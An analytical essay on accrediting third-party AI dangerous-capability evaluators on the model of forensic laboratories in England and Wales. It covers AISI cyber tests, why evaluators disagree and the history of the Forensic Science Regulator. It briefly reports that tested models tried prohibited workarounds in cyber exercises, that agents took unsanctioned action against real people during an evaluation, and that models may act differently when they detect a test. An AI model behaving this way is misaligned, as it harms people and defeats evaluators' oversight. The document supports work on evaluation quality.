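# Accrediting AI evaluators on the model of forensic laboratories

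## Dangerous-capability evaluations and what accreditation means

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause severe harm, such as carrying out a serious cyberattack. Developers run these evaluations on their own models, as do separate organisations called third-party evaluators. The findings inform a company's decisions about whether to release a model and with what safeguards. Few formal checks show whether these evaluators are competent. England and Wales had a similar problem with digital forensics, the work of extracting evidence from phones and computers. They responded with accreditation, in which an independent body examines a laboratory and formally recognises that it can carry out named tests competently. A statutory code has backed that system since October 2023. How far the system could serve as a model for AI evaluators depends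 first on what an evaluation consists of.

### One evaluation, step by step

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for hacking ability. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes one such test, from April 2026, of a model made by the American company Anthropic. AISI tested whether the model could find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems by itself, and whether it could combine these steps into an attack on a whole network.

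*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, advises evaluators to define in advance exactly what they mean to measure. The Network's members are nine countries and the European Union. Its guidance covers simpler tests than AISI's, though it says that many of the practices carry over. A test's construct validity is the degree to which it measures what its makers say it measures. A cyber test can easily have low construct validity, because a model that was trained on the exercises and their solutions may score well without being able to break into anything new.

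AISI used two kinds of task. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the player has to break into a mock computer system to read a hidden string of text, the "flag". AISI's exercises range from non-expert to expert level, but each tests a skill in isolation, whereas a real intrusion chains dozens of steps across many machines. So AISI also built a "cyber range", a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates a human would need 20 hours to complete.

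The next step is elicitation, the use of prompting, tools and training to draw out a model's best performance. A model with a muddled prompt, or with no tool for running code, may fail at tasks it could otherwise do. The evaluator also decides how much work the model may do, measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on the harder exercises and 100 million on the range. It made about five attempts at the exercises and ten at the range, because the same model may succeed on one run and fail on the next. Evaluators who adjust their prompts along the way should do so on different exercises from the ones they report, so that they don't tailor the prompts to the test.

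A program can grade a flag by comparing two strings, and on the range AISI counted completed steps. For tasks with no single right answer, evaluators often have a second AI model mark the work against written criteria. A captured flag does not always mean that the model solved the exercise, so someone has to read the logs. When AISI checked five leading models for cheating in cyber exercises, all five tried workarounds or actions that the rules prohibited, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

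Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. It took over the whole simulated network in three of ten attempts and completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Evaluators can most easily overreach when they interpret such results. The simulated network had no defenders watching and no penalty for setting off alarms, so AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks once it had access to them. AISI would not say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. The model also failed on a second simulated network, built around industrial control systems, but it got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part, so AISI did not infer that it was bad at attacking industrial systems.

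### Who tests, and what depends on it

Developers do much of the testing themselves. Most large developers have published safety frameworks, which set out what the company will do if a model reaches a certain level of danger. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) reports that most of these frameworks describe a systematic process for identifying extreme cyber risks. Governments also test models. In July 2026 AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, published a joint assessment of a Chinese model, NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). Other evaluators include non-profits such as METR, best known for estimating how long a software task a model can complete, and companies such as Irregular, which specialises in security. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that OpenAI's model found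 previously unknown flaws in widely used software and mobile devices, which is more direct evidence than any mock network can give.

In one recent case, a company's risk classification and a government's advice to industry both drew support from a few dozen runs on one simulated network. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) described the institute's hardest range so far, a network with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards switched off, GPT-6.2 Astra broke into it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. OpenAI had already rated GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical" for cyber capability under its own framework. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reported AISI's statement that its findings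 supported the rating. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber-defence agency, told organisations to reassess their resilience.

The people who rely on such findings usually see only what the developer and the evaluator choose to publish. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that when developers give outsiders access to non-public information, they mostly do it through one-off contracts and can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the work. Customers also can't easily tell a good evaluator from a bad one. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) called the quality of goods and services in the market for checking AI systems "currently unclear", though that market is far wider than dangerous-capability testing.

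### Why competent teams disagree

In late 2024, government institutes from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran the same public tests on the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. Although their experts met weekly and all three teams could run the open model themselves, their first results differed. On a set of school-level arithmetic problems, Singapore first measured 89.9% accuracy, the UK 94.8% and the US 96.4% (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The teams had to share code and output logs to find out why. Their software differed in how it picked the final answer out of the model's text and in how much text the model could write before a limit cut it off. After the fixes, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2%.

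A reading-comprehension test in the same exercise produced a wider gap, this time without a mistake by either team. The US team scored the model at 82.7 and the UK team at 73.3. The US team had spent longer refining its instructions and had the model reason step by step before answering. Both scores accurately reflect what the model did under the conditions each team chose, but they are little help to a reader who wants to know what the model can do.

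Grading is another source of disagreement. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) compares a public benchmark's built-in scoring with an AI judge's verdicts on 2,160 runs in which AI agents attempted the benchmark's tasks. The two agreed on 56.2% of the runs. When the judge marked the same run twice, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, so a team that used only the judge and checked only its consistency would have found nothing wrong.

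These errors can make a model look either more or less capable than it is. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that when AISI tested the model on AISI's hardest range in November, a set-up error gave the model a head start. But wrongly concluding that a model lacks a dangerous capability is the more serious mistake. A false alarm leads a company to delay a release or add safeguards it did not need, and further testing can correct that. A false all-clear may lead the company to release a dangerous model without safeguards, and nobody then has a reason to test it again.

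It is also easy to conclude wrongly that a model lacks a capability. One clean success proves that a model can do a task, but a failure shows only that this team did not get it to with these tools and this budget. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, no model that AISI tested could finish The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens. An evaluator who stopped at ten million, to save money or because that had been enough for last year's models, would have reported that no AI could take over the network. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at two million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million, enough to cross a threshold in a risk assessment. The longer runs cost about $10 each on average, but the expense adds up over many tasks and repeats.

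Faulty equipment has the same effect. In a joint exercise by the UK, the EU's AI Office and Australia, the two models under test ran into bugs in the simulated machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. AISI's *International joint testing exercise* says the bugs may have led the teams to underestimate the models. Models also change under the same name. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in six of ten attempts instead of three, and completed the industrial range that the earlier version had failed to complete. So a negative result deserves about as much trust as the skill and effort of the team behind it, which readers of the published report are least able to judge.

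### Accreditation, certification and audit

Accreditation is formal recognition, by a body set up for the purpose, that an organisation is competent to carry out specific tests or inspections. In the UK, that body is the United Kingdom Accreditation Service (UKAS).

Certification confirms that a product, a person or a management system meets a standard. People confuse it with accreditation partly because an accreditation body can accredit the firms that issue certificates. In 2025, for example, UKAS piloted accreditation for firms that certify companies' management of AI against the standard ISO/IEC 42001. Such a certificate shows customers that a company runs its AI work in an orderly way, but not whether the company could find out what a model is capable of.

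An audit checks an organisation's claims and practices against stated criteria. Brundage and colleagues define "frontier AI auditing" as rigorous third-party verification of leading developers' safety and security claims, based on deep access to non-public information. An auditor may run dangerous-capability evaluations or check someone else's. Accreditation would then apply to the auditor, and the same paper recommends setting up a programme to provide it.

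The international standard ISO/IEC 17025 sets requirements for competent testing laboratories. Crime-scene work falls under ISO/IEC 17020, a sister standard for inspection bodies. UKAS sends assessors to compare a forensic laboratory with the standard. If the laboratory passes, UKAS grants accreditation that covers only the activities on a list called the schedule of accreditation. When the laboratory then examines a phone and reports a result, nobody from UKAS checks that particular result, so the court's confidence in it rests on the assessment. The National Institute of Justice's *Police Crime Lab Accreditation Initiative* (2024), which deals with American laboratories, makes the modest claim that accreditation ensures that a laboratory clearly states what it does, and establishes that it actually does it.

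That does not establish whether the laboratory's work is any good, which forensic practice checks in two further ways. Method validation uses documented tests to show that a whole method, not only its tools, is fit for a stated purpose and has known limits. For a laboratory that examines phones, this could include loading a test handset with known messages and checking whether the full procedure recovers them. In a proficiency test, several laboratories examine the same material and an organiser scores each against an assigned answer. The three institutes' 2024 exercise came close to being a proficiency test, but it had no assigned answer because no one knew the model's true score.

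### Why digital forensics

No published proposal seems to apply the forensic regime to AI evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want an "auditor of auditors", but they model it on the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies. The parallel with forensic phone laboratories therefore needs justification.

The best argument for modelling the accreditation of AI evaluators on digital forensics is that both fields examine software that keeps changing. A new version of an operating system or a messaging app can defeat an extraction method that worked the month before. The problem is worse for AI evaluators. AISI spent five months building its hardest cyber range, and two models solved it the first time they were tested on it. Both fields also report to people who cannot check the work by repeating it, such as jurors in forensics and ministers in AI evaluation. Negative results are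 ambiguous in both fields too. In a forensic report, for example, a message that the software failed to recover looks the same as one that never existed.

The main difference is that a model, unlike a seized phone, may respond to being examined. A phone can lock itself or be wiped remotely, but what it holds does not depend on who is looking. A model under test can also act on the world outside the test. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that, during a cyber evaluation, agents with internet access had taken sustained action against real people, well beyond their task. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and resumed most of its testing around the start of October, with live monitoring and tighter controls on internet access, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). A private security tester had also reported its own incident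 in August, according to CyberScoop's *AISI, OpenAI report more ‘unsanctioned’ model hacks*.

A model may also behave differently because something in the task reveals that it is a test. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns evaluators of this, and adds that a model may have detected a test even if its written reasoning doesn't mention one. An AI evaluator who finds nothing has to ask, as a phone examiner would, whether the method missed something, and also whether the model would have behaved the same way without clues that the task was a test.

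## How forensic laboratories came to be regulated in England and Wales

The government created the post of Forensic Science Regulator for England and Wales in 2007. The Regulator could set standards but could not enforce them until its first legal powers came into force in July 2022. The voluntary period is as useful a guide for AI evaluators as the law that followed, because a scheme for evaluators would probably start out voluntary too.

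### From a register of experts to a Regulator

*The UK forensic science regulator* (Amoako and McCartney) traces the idea of regulation to wrongful convictions in the 1970s and 1980s in which unreliable forensic evidence played a part. A Royal Commission looked into the problem and in 1993 recommended a council to oversee forensic science. A voluntary register of individual experts came first, in 1999. According to *The Regulation of Quality Standards in Forensic Science* (Rennison, 2008), a lecture by the first permanent Regulator, the register's planners counted on about 10,500 people joining, enough for the fees to cover the costs. Far fewer joined, and the register depended on public money until it closed in 2009.

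Besides low membership, the register had another weakness. A conscientious examiner who follows a laboratory's faulty method will still get wrong results, yet the register's supporters believed that the way employers organised the work was secondary as long as individual experts kept up high standards.

Meanwhile forensic science was becoming a market. The state laboratory, the Forensic Science Service, had always set standards for the field and advised the government on it. In the 1990s it began to charge police forces for its work and compete with private laboratories, which made it difficult for it to keep setting standards for the field. In 2005 a House of Commons committee also complained that there was no agreed procedure for validating a technique before it reached court. The committee wanted an advisory council to oversee the market. Ministers rejected that in 2007 and instead appointed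 a single Regulator to oversee the quality of forensic work but not the market.

Rennison himself saw a paradox in the job, because he thought that standards were generally high and that cross-examination was good at exposing flawed science. He still saw a need for a Regulator because nobody was responsible for checking whether the existing patchwork of controls had gaps. One gap was digital forensics, a growing area of police work with few quality standards. With a staff of seven, he could not inspect laboratories, so he planned to set the standards and leave the checking to others, above all UKAS, which could withdraw a laboratory's accreditation. He expected to manage without legislation.

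### Why voluntary standards fell short

In 2010 the government announced that it would close the Forensic Science Service, which was losing money, and the laboratory shut in 2012. It had held about 60% of the market. Hansard's *Commons Chamber* (2020) quotes the MPs who warned that ministers had not thought enough about whether private laboratories could take on so much work. Police forces took a lot of the work in-house, which made them competitors of the laboratories they bought from. MPs had raised this risk in 2011, according to a later UK Parliament report.

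The Regulator published a first code of practice in 2011 but could do nothing to a laboratory that ignored it. By March 2013 Rennison had changed his mind about legislation. He told MPs that he had achieved all he could on a voluntary basis, according to Research Professional News' *Statutory powers needed to monitor forensic science* (2013).

His successor, Gillian Tully, explained why in evidence to peers, published as the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee's *Forensic Science* (2019). Without legal powers, she had to rely on persuasion, police contracts or the courts. She could try to persuade police chiefs, but they had many other urgent demands on shrinking budgets. The police wrote the standards into their contracts for most of the core forensic sciences, where compliance was good. In digital forensics, however, many laboratories had missed a 2017 deadline for accreditation,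 and the police had just extended their largest contract with a supplier that did not meet the standards, although compliant suppliers were available. For the courts, she had asked experts to declare in their statements when they did not comply with her codes, but lawyers rarely challenged the admissibility of forensic evidence, and a Home Office review found that some judges did not know about the accreditation requirements.

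Laboratories also had a commercial reason to put off accreditation. They competed mainly on price, so one that paid for accreditation risked losing work to one that had not. Several small companies had said openly that they would not move towards compliance until someone could enforce it. At sexual assault referral centres, Tully had found DNA swabs contaminated by the handling of different victims on the same day, but the bodies that paid for the centres were also unlikely to fund the necessary testing unless they had to.

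Tully's best evidence for making accreditation a legal duty came from police fingerprint bureaux, which had until October 2018 to become accredited. The national police lead had written to her fellow chief officers, but the response was fairly limited. Around May of that year, forces learned that regulations implementing a European law would make accreditation compulsory. By Tully's account, the extra effort came only after that. She described the increase in pace as enormous and expected about 80% of bureaux to be compliant by the following March. The law was not the only cause, because a national police programme also began helping the bureaux around the time forces learned of the regulations.

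In *Forensic science and the criminal justice system* (2019), the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee called the quality and delivery of forensic science in England and Wales "inadequate" and said statutory powers were urgently needed. It blamed budget cuts and the growth of digital evidence as well as weak regulation. Key Forensic Services, a large provider, had collapsed in 2018. Other laboratories took on its cases, and their error rates rose while staff worked overtime. An enforcement power would not have prevented this, and Tully warned the committee that enforcing standards without addressing funding could cause new problems.

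The Home Office's *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 Explanatory Notes* (2021) list earlier calls for statutory powers from a Commons committee in 2011, 2013 and 2016, and from the senior judge Sir Brian Leveson in 2015. The government consulted on the idea in 2013, promised in 2016 to develop proposals, and in 2018 backed an MP's bill that made no progress. It then left the measure out of a Queen's Speech, the government's list of planned laws, and the committee's chair protested, according to Research Professional News' *Science and Technology Committee demands answers from Home Office*. Tully attributed the delay to a lack of parliamentary time. Money was hardly the obstacle, since the Home Office eventually estimated the extra cost at £220,000 a year, according to the House of Lords Library's *Forensic Science Regulator Bill* (2021).

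In 2020 Darren Jones, a Labour MP, won a place in the ballot that lets backbenchers introduce bills, and he used it to introduce this bill. Another MP asked him whether the Regulator needed new powers or was making poor use of those she already had. Jones replied that she had spent years on encouragement and coordination and that providers had still not reached the standard. The bill became law on 29 April 2021. The Regulator then had to draft a statutory code, consult on it and get it through both Houses of Parliament. The Code took effect on 2 October 2023.

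It is hard to say how much the voluntary system had achieved by then. Amoako and McCartney, who interviewed 18 forensic scientists and others with a stake in the system, judged the Regulator's role not "fit for purpose" because nobody had good evidence of its effect on the laboratories' work. This lack of evidence is a reason to doubt the voluntary system, but it does not show that a compulsory one would do better.

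### What the Code covers

The UK Parliament's *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021* defines a forensic science activity as any activity "relating to the application of scientific methods" for investigating crime in England and Wales or for preparing or presenting evidence in criminal proceedings there. This definition would cover almost any technical work for the police, including developing new methods. Parliament kept it broad so that the law would not fall behind the science, and left the Regulator to choose which activities the Code would govern.

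The first version of the Code defined 51 activities and applied to 34 of them straight away. The current text, the Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2025), gives each activity a reference number. The Code applies, for example, to DIG 100, the capture, processing and analysis of data from digital storage devices. It does not yet apply to the analysis of communications network data or of speech recordings, but the Regulator lists such activities so that the people who do them can prepare.

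The Code applies to anyone who carries out a listed activity, including police officers, whatever their job title. A "forensic unit" can be a company, a police team or one person working alone. Most listed activities require accreditation. For some, where the Regulator judges lighter control proportionate to the risk, a unit may instead follow the Code's general governance rules and a separate framework, in some cases one written by the National Police Chiefs' Council. Outsiders can also be exempt. For example, a glass manufacturer's engineer who gives expert evidence once, and has worked on no other criminal case in the previous twelve months, does not need accreditation but must still use validated methods.

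### How a unit gets and keeps accreditation

UKAS assesses forensic laboratories against both ISO/IEC 17025 and the Code. The ISO standard applies to all testing laboratories and covers staff competence, the validity of methods, equipment and premises, and the handling of samples and records. The Code adds requirements that arise from criminal justice, such as declarations to the court. Where the ISO standard is open to interpretation, the Regulator's interpretation prevails.

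The unit complies only if its schedule of accreditation lists the ISO standard, the Code and each sub-activity it performs. A laboratory can therefore comply for one part of an activity but not for another that the same people do in the same room. UKAS has to assess everything on the schedule at least once in a four-year cycle. It charges by time, so an unprepared laboratory pays more. The laboratory also has to waive confidentiality so that UKAS can pass relevant findings to the Regulator.

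Neither UKAS nor the Regulator tells laboratories which technique to use. As Amoako and McCartney point out, two laboratories can be accredited for the same work and do it differently. Accredited AI evaluators could presumably differ in the same way. Accreditation would not have closed the nine-point gap between the American and British scores on the 2024 reading-comprehension test, because each team could have documented and defended its own way of prompting the model.

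### Who answers for the work, and who hears about mistakes

Each unit must name a senior accountable individual. In any unit of two or more people, this must be someone at the level of a director, partner or chief officer, with the authority to spend money on fixing problems. A quality manager below that level cannot fill the role. The named person is accountable for the unit's compliance with the Code and for the risk that bad work could damage an investigation or a trial, and deals with the Regulator on the unit's behalf in any investigation. Tully had described chief officers who wanted good forensic science but kept finding more urgent things to pay for, and the rule makes one of them accountable for that choice.

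Units must also report their own faulty work to the Regulator if it could affect an investigation, prejudice a trial, cause adverse public comment or be against the public interest. They must do so as soon as they have confirmed the failure, without waiting for a long review to end. They then submit a fuller report on how they found the problem, what caused it, whether it affected one case or many, and what they have done to stop it happening again. The duty can be triggered by a poor result in a proficiency test, a method found to give wrong answers, or criticism from a judge.

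The unit may assess a failure's seriousness for its own purposes, but only the Regulator decides whether it poses the kind of risk the Act covers. There is good reason not to leave that decision to the laboratory, which has the most to lose from admitting a flaw in a method it has used. Unlike one examiner's mistake, such a flaw can cast doubt on hundreds or thousands of past results.

### Investigations and compliance notices

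A breach of the Code does not by itself allow the Regulator to use the Act's enforcement powers. Under section 5, the Regulator may investigate if there is reason to believe that someone may be doing forensic work in a way that creates a "substantial risk" of harming an investigation or the course of justice. The Regulator counts a risk as substantial if it is more than theoretical or remote, which is a fairly low threshold. During an investigation, the Regulator can demand documents and other information, including oral answers, and can ask a court for an injunction against anyone who refuses.

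Section 6 allows the Regulator to go further and serve a compliance notice. This orders the recipient to take specified steps by a set date, and it can ban them from specified forensic work until they have done so. To serve one, the Regulator must believe that the person's work creates a substantial risk, and may take breaches of the Code into account. Jones relied on this test to answer practitioners who feared that the law would condemn sound work on technicalities. Recipients can appeal to a tribunal on the ground that the notice rests on a factual mistake, is wrong in law or is unreasonable. The tribunal can suspend the notice during the appeal.

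The Act contains no fines, but anyone who receives a compliance notice must disclose it as an adverse finding and declare it in reports until the Regulator certifies that they have corrected the problem. For a laboratory that earns its income by giving evidence, this might well be worse than a fine. An investigation under section 5 does not trigger these duties, because it is not in itself a finding against anyone.

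Police forces are subject to these powers, but sections 5 to 8 do not bind other parts of the Crown, such as government departments. If a department's laboratory breaks the Code, the Regulator can only offer advice or publish a report. An AI law that copied the Act word for word would leave the enforcement powers inapplicable to AISI, which is part of a government department and probably the country's most influential evaluator.

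### One phone, from seizure to court

Suppose the police arrest a man accused of sending threats and seize his phone. The officers package it, label it and record who has handled it, all of which the Code normally treats as part of the forensic activity. How much of the Code applies depends on what they do next. The Crown Prosecution Service's guidance, *Forensic Science Regulator Act 2021 and the Forensic Science Regulator's Code*, written for the first version of the Code, advises that taking screenshots of messages on a phone is not normally a forensic science activity. Downloading the same messages through a "kiosk", a machine that copies data from phones, is a forensic science activity, though the Code makes special provision for kiosks.

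In this case the phone goes to an accredited laboratory. The examiner finds out what the investigators need to know and plans the examination around it. She should have only the information the task requires, because other details, such as the suspect's previous convictions, might bias her reading of an ambiguous message. She follows a written procedure that the laboratory has validated. The popularity of extraction software does not count as validation. Even if the manufacturer or another laboratory has tested the method, her laboratory must show that it works for this purpose when its own staff use it, and must understand where it fails. The laboratory checks and reviews her critical findings, and it keeps full records so that it can explain the work if the defence asks.

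Her report must include a declaration, and the wording depends on how she did the work. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Declarations of Compliance and Non-Compliance with the Code of Practice version 2* (2026) sets out the options. If all her work followed the Code, she declares that she has complied with it to the best of her knowledge and belief. She makes the declaration personally, about her own work, and must be able to defend it in court. The declaration covers the whole report, so if she recovered the messages by an accredited method but did one other part of the work outside the Code, she must declare non-compliance and explain it in an annex.

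The annex must cover the competence of the people involved, the validity of the method, its documentation, the equipment and the working environment. The Regulator wants it short, ideally with no more than three key actions that reduced the risk, so that a judge can find what matters. The examiner must also confirm that she still considers the evidence reliable. If she doesn't, she should consider whether to report it at all.

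A separate wording applies to methods that a laboratory has only just introduced or seldom uses. Suppose the threats were in an obscure app that the laboratory's usual method cannot read, so the examiner uses another method that is not on the schedule of accreditation. If the whole unit uses it no more than once in any three months, the Code counts it as infrequently used. The laboratory must still have validated it, and the examiner must still show that she is competent, which she can do by practising regularly on control samples. If she does not, the laboratory must verify the method again just before the real examination, at least by testing it on reference material such as a handset with known contents. It must then examine the real phone more than once. For a method outside the schedule, the laboratory must also repeat the verification if more than twelve months have passed since the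 last use or if any component has changed.

The examiner then declares that she has complied with the Code's requirements for new or infrequently used methods, that this method is outside the schedule of accreditation, and that an annex describes how she controlled the risk. If the app becomes popular and the laboratory starts to use the method routinely, the laboratory must seek accreditation for it. A laboratory that is piloting a new method on live cases must also disclose that.

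This provision is for exceptions in a phone laboratory, but AI evaluators would need it all the time, because new models quickly become too capable for existing tests, as happened with AISI's hardest cyber range. If each new range counted as a new method, most of the evaluations that governments care about would be reported under the alternative wording, and an accreditation body would have assessed mainly tests that were no longer very informative. Accreditation would have to cover how a team builds and checks its tests, as well as the individual tests.

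Finally, the court decides how to treat a breach of the Code. Under section 4 of the Act, a breach does not in itself make anyone liable to civil or criminal proceedings, but a court may take it into account. Parliament chose not to make non-compliant evidence inadmissible. The CPS tells prosecutors not to reject evidence solely for non-compliance, and expects that most arguments will be about how much weight it deserves. The outcome depends largely on whether the case rests on the phone alone, whether another expert disagrees, and how convincing the annex is. A judge with doubts can exclude the evidence, or admit it and direct the jury on how far to trust it. The Act provides only one way to stop an expert from testifying, which is a compliance notice. A notice can prohibit testimony because giving evidence is itself a forensic activity.

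The declaration therefore works only if someone reads it critically. The CPS advises prosecutors that they can normally rely on what experts declare, and need to enquire further only in limited circumstances, such as when another expert raises a query. If a defendant's lawyer can't get funding for a second expert, there may be no one to raise such a query.

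## The case for accreditation: what assessors found in digital forensics laboratories

Supporters of accreditation think a trial is a bad place to find out that a laboratory does poor work. By then the evidence has already steered the investigation, and the defence may have no expert to question it. An assessor who visits the laboratory can spot faults earlier and make the laboratory correct them. The main evidence that this happens comes from *Quality Standards for Digital Forensics*, by Tully, Cohen and colleagues, published in 2020, while Gillian Tully was still the Regulator. Practitioners were arguing, mostly from theory and anecdote, about whether accreditation suited digital forensics at all. Tully and her co-authors wanted to settle the argument with data from UKAS's assessments from 2015 to 2019 and the problems reported to the Regulator since 2012.

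### What the assessors counted

Between 2015 and the summer of 2018, UKAS carried out about 61 first assessments of digital forensics units in 30 organisations. Of these, 36 covered computers, 20 phones and 5 video. The assessors read each unit's procedures and records and watched its staff at work. When something failed to meet the standard, they recorded a mandatory finding. The unit had to correct the fault and send evidence of the correction before UKAS would accredit it.

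The assessors recorded 2,972 mandatory findings, an average of 49 per visit. Fourteen of the 61 assessments ended with no offer of accreditation or an offer that covered less than the unit had applied for. UKAS had to make an extra visit in 56% of cases. Units waited an average of 19 months between applying and gaining accreditation. UKAS's *Further supplementary written evidence (FRS0104)*, sent to the House of Lords in January 2019, reports that the number of findings per visit ranged from 11 to 136 and the wait from 9 to 26 months.

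Poor documents and records for managing quality, technical procedures that lacked detail, and weak validation made up almost half of the mandatory findings. Only 3% concerned staff who worked badly or ignored their procedures. Assessors who watched examiners at work were often satisfied that the examiners were competent, but the units lacked evidence of it. They cited the courses their staff had attended, their years of service and the commercial software they used, though they had no data showing that the software was valid. UKAS concluded that there was little objective evidence that a unit produced reliable results until it had started to validate its methods, test its staff and check its output.

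From September 2018 to April 2019, UKAS made 29 follow-up visits to units it had already accredited. The average number of mandatory findings fell to 20. Fewer concerned the management system, and a larger share were technical. Units now had written procedures, and assessors more often found staff departing from them. At one unit, examiners were using untested updates of a disk-copying program on real cases.

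### What the faults looked like

UKAS cautioned that these totals don't show how serious the faults were. The individual examples are more persuasive. In one test, a member of staff copying the contents of a computer in front of an assessor didn't use the right key to control the start-up, and the computer booted three times. Booting a computer can change the files on it, so examiners try to copy a disk without starting the machine normally. At another unit, a laptop fell off the table while an assessor was watching, and nobody recorded the fall.

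Other faults could have lost evidence. One examiner's drives held about 300 cases that nobody had backed up or archived. Another unit issued its reports in an old spreadsheet format that holds at most 65,536 rows. If a phone contained more entries than that, the report could have left out the rest, and a detective reading it would have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

Some laboratories had evidence of a problem and did nothing about it. One unit had signed off a validation even though the log contained two errors marked "altered hash". A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and if it changes, the contents have changed. Another unit's own tests showed that its write blocker, software meant to stop the examiner's computer from altering the evidence, was not wholly fit for purpose, but the unit had not tested an alternative. Many units had tested only their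 tools and not the whole method. Elsewhere, a manager who lacked the technical knowledge to judge staff had certified them as competent, and trainees were signing statements for real cases before finishing their training.

The units had mostly failed to find these faults themselves, which is a good argument for bringing in outsiders. One had carried out internal audits, but these revealed far less non-compliance than UKAS found. Units also checked finished casework, but Tully and colleagues report that none of the existing checks could give assurance that an examiner had not missed a significant amount of data.

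Units also found faults while preparing for the assessment. A number discovered problems with their methods or tools when they validated them, and others began testing staff regularly and learned that some were not competent. Much of the benefit seems to have come from making units do tests they had not done before, although some units failed to tell their examiners the results.

### What it cost

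The first assessments took UKAS 4.75 to 19.25 days and cost £4,200 to £16,500. The costs for two organisations of similar size, seeking accreditation for similar work, differed by as much as £8,700 because one needed extra visits and more checking of its corrections. Fees have since risen. In December 2025 UKAS's chief executive, Matt Gantley, told the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee that the smallest forensic provider paid about £6,000 a year and that the most common bill was about £20,000 (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2025).

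The fee may well be the smaller part of the cost. A laboratory also has to validate its methods, test its staff and run a quality system, and Tully and colleagues had no reliable estimate of these costs. At the 2025 hearing Marc Bailey, the current Regulator, still had no figures for what police forces spend on compliance or would need to spend. Without those figures, nobody can say whether spending the same money on, for example, more examiners or better tools would have prevented more errors.

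Some of the work of accreditation is duplicated, because every laboratory has to validate its methods for itself. Tully and her co-authors proposed a shared bank of test data with known contents, central testing of common tools and a ready-made set of management policies. Each laboratory would still have to show that its own method worked from start to finish.

### Complaints to the Regulator

The study also covers problems that people reported to the Regulator. Between April 2012 and August 2019 the Regulator received 53 reports about digital forensics. Six contained too little information to assess, leaving 47, although the paper's introduction gives the total as 48. Laboratories reported themselves in 17 cases and third parties reported them in 28. The Regulator found the other two in court judgments.

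Seventeen of the 47 reports concerned the analysis of images, such as CCTV footage. Fourteen of those involved a lack of expertise, nine involved an invalid method, and some involved both. Two companies accounted for nine of the reports. Another 27 concerned general digital forensics and covered a wider range of problems, including lost data, poor handling of evidence and failure to disclose a method's limits.

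No organisation in England and Wales was accredited for image analysis at the time, so the specialism with the most complaints was one whose work no assessor had approved. This is what one would expect if accreditation prevents bad work, but image analysis is also a difficult field in which experts disagree about whether common methods are reliable. The study also doesn't include the number of cases in each specialism, so it is impossible to compare their complaint rates.

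The number of complaints is a poor measure of the regime, because accredited laboratories must report their own serious mistakes. Reports therefore tend to rise as standards come in, and Tully and colleagues say this has happened in one forensic discipline after another. By December 2025 the Regulator was receiving three or four reports a week across all of forensic science. Bailey welcomed the increase, because laboratories had begun to report near misses as well as failures. He may be right, but if so, a high number of reports can't also be evidence of bad work.

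### How far the evidence goes

Some of the authors had an interest in the outcome. Tully, as Regulator, was responsible for the accreditation requirement, which she had inherited from her predecessor, Rennison. David Compton worked for UKAS, which depends on the fees it charges for assessments and whose assessors had recorded the findings. Neil Cohen worked for the government's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, though the paper doesn't say whether it had any stake in the regime. The other three were at universities, and one of them, Gareth Davies, thought that accreditation might suit routine work such as copying a disk but might not suit interpreting what is on it. The accreditations that UKAS had granted don't show whether he was right, because most were for routine work. By April 2019, 43 organisations held accreditation for copying computers and only 16 for analysing them.

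The study counts mandatory findings, which is a bigger problem than who wrote it. A mandatory finding records a failure to conform to the standard, whether or not the failure affected anyone's case. A finding about boxes and a wooden pallet stored in a server room, a fire hazard, counts the same as the finding about the computer that booted three times. The study does not link the findings to wrong results in real cases, so it can't show how many wrong results accreditation prevented.

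The fall from 49 findings to 20 isn't a reliable measure of improvement either. UKAS makes follow-up visits only to units that have passed, so the units that failed had dropped out of the average. A follow-up visit may also cover less, since UKAS needs to assess everything on the schedule only once every four years. The study had no comparison group of units outside the scheme, some of which may also have improved over the same period. And 20 findings is still a lot for units that had just corrected every fault the first assessors found, so either new faults had appeared or the first assessors had missed them.

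Peter Sommer, a critic of the policy, had pointed out quality failures in laboratories that were already accredited. Tully and colleagues agreed that accreditation can't prevent every error but replied that this is no reason to discount the errors it does prevent. They cited the corrections as evidence of improvement, since a unit had to make a change for each finding and prove it had done so.

This reply works better for some findings than for others. A unit that stops using a spreadsheet format that can cut off data will produce more reliable reports, and no control group is needed to show this. Rewriting a policy document that an assessor found incomplete improves a unit's work only if the document was worth requiring. The study gives good evidence that outside assessors find real faults that laboratories have missed and get them corrected, but much weaker evidence about how large the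 benefit is.

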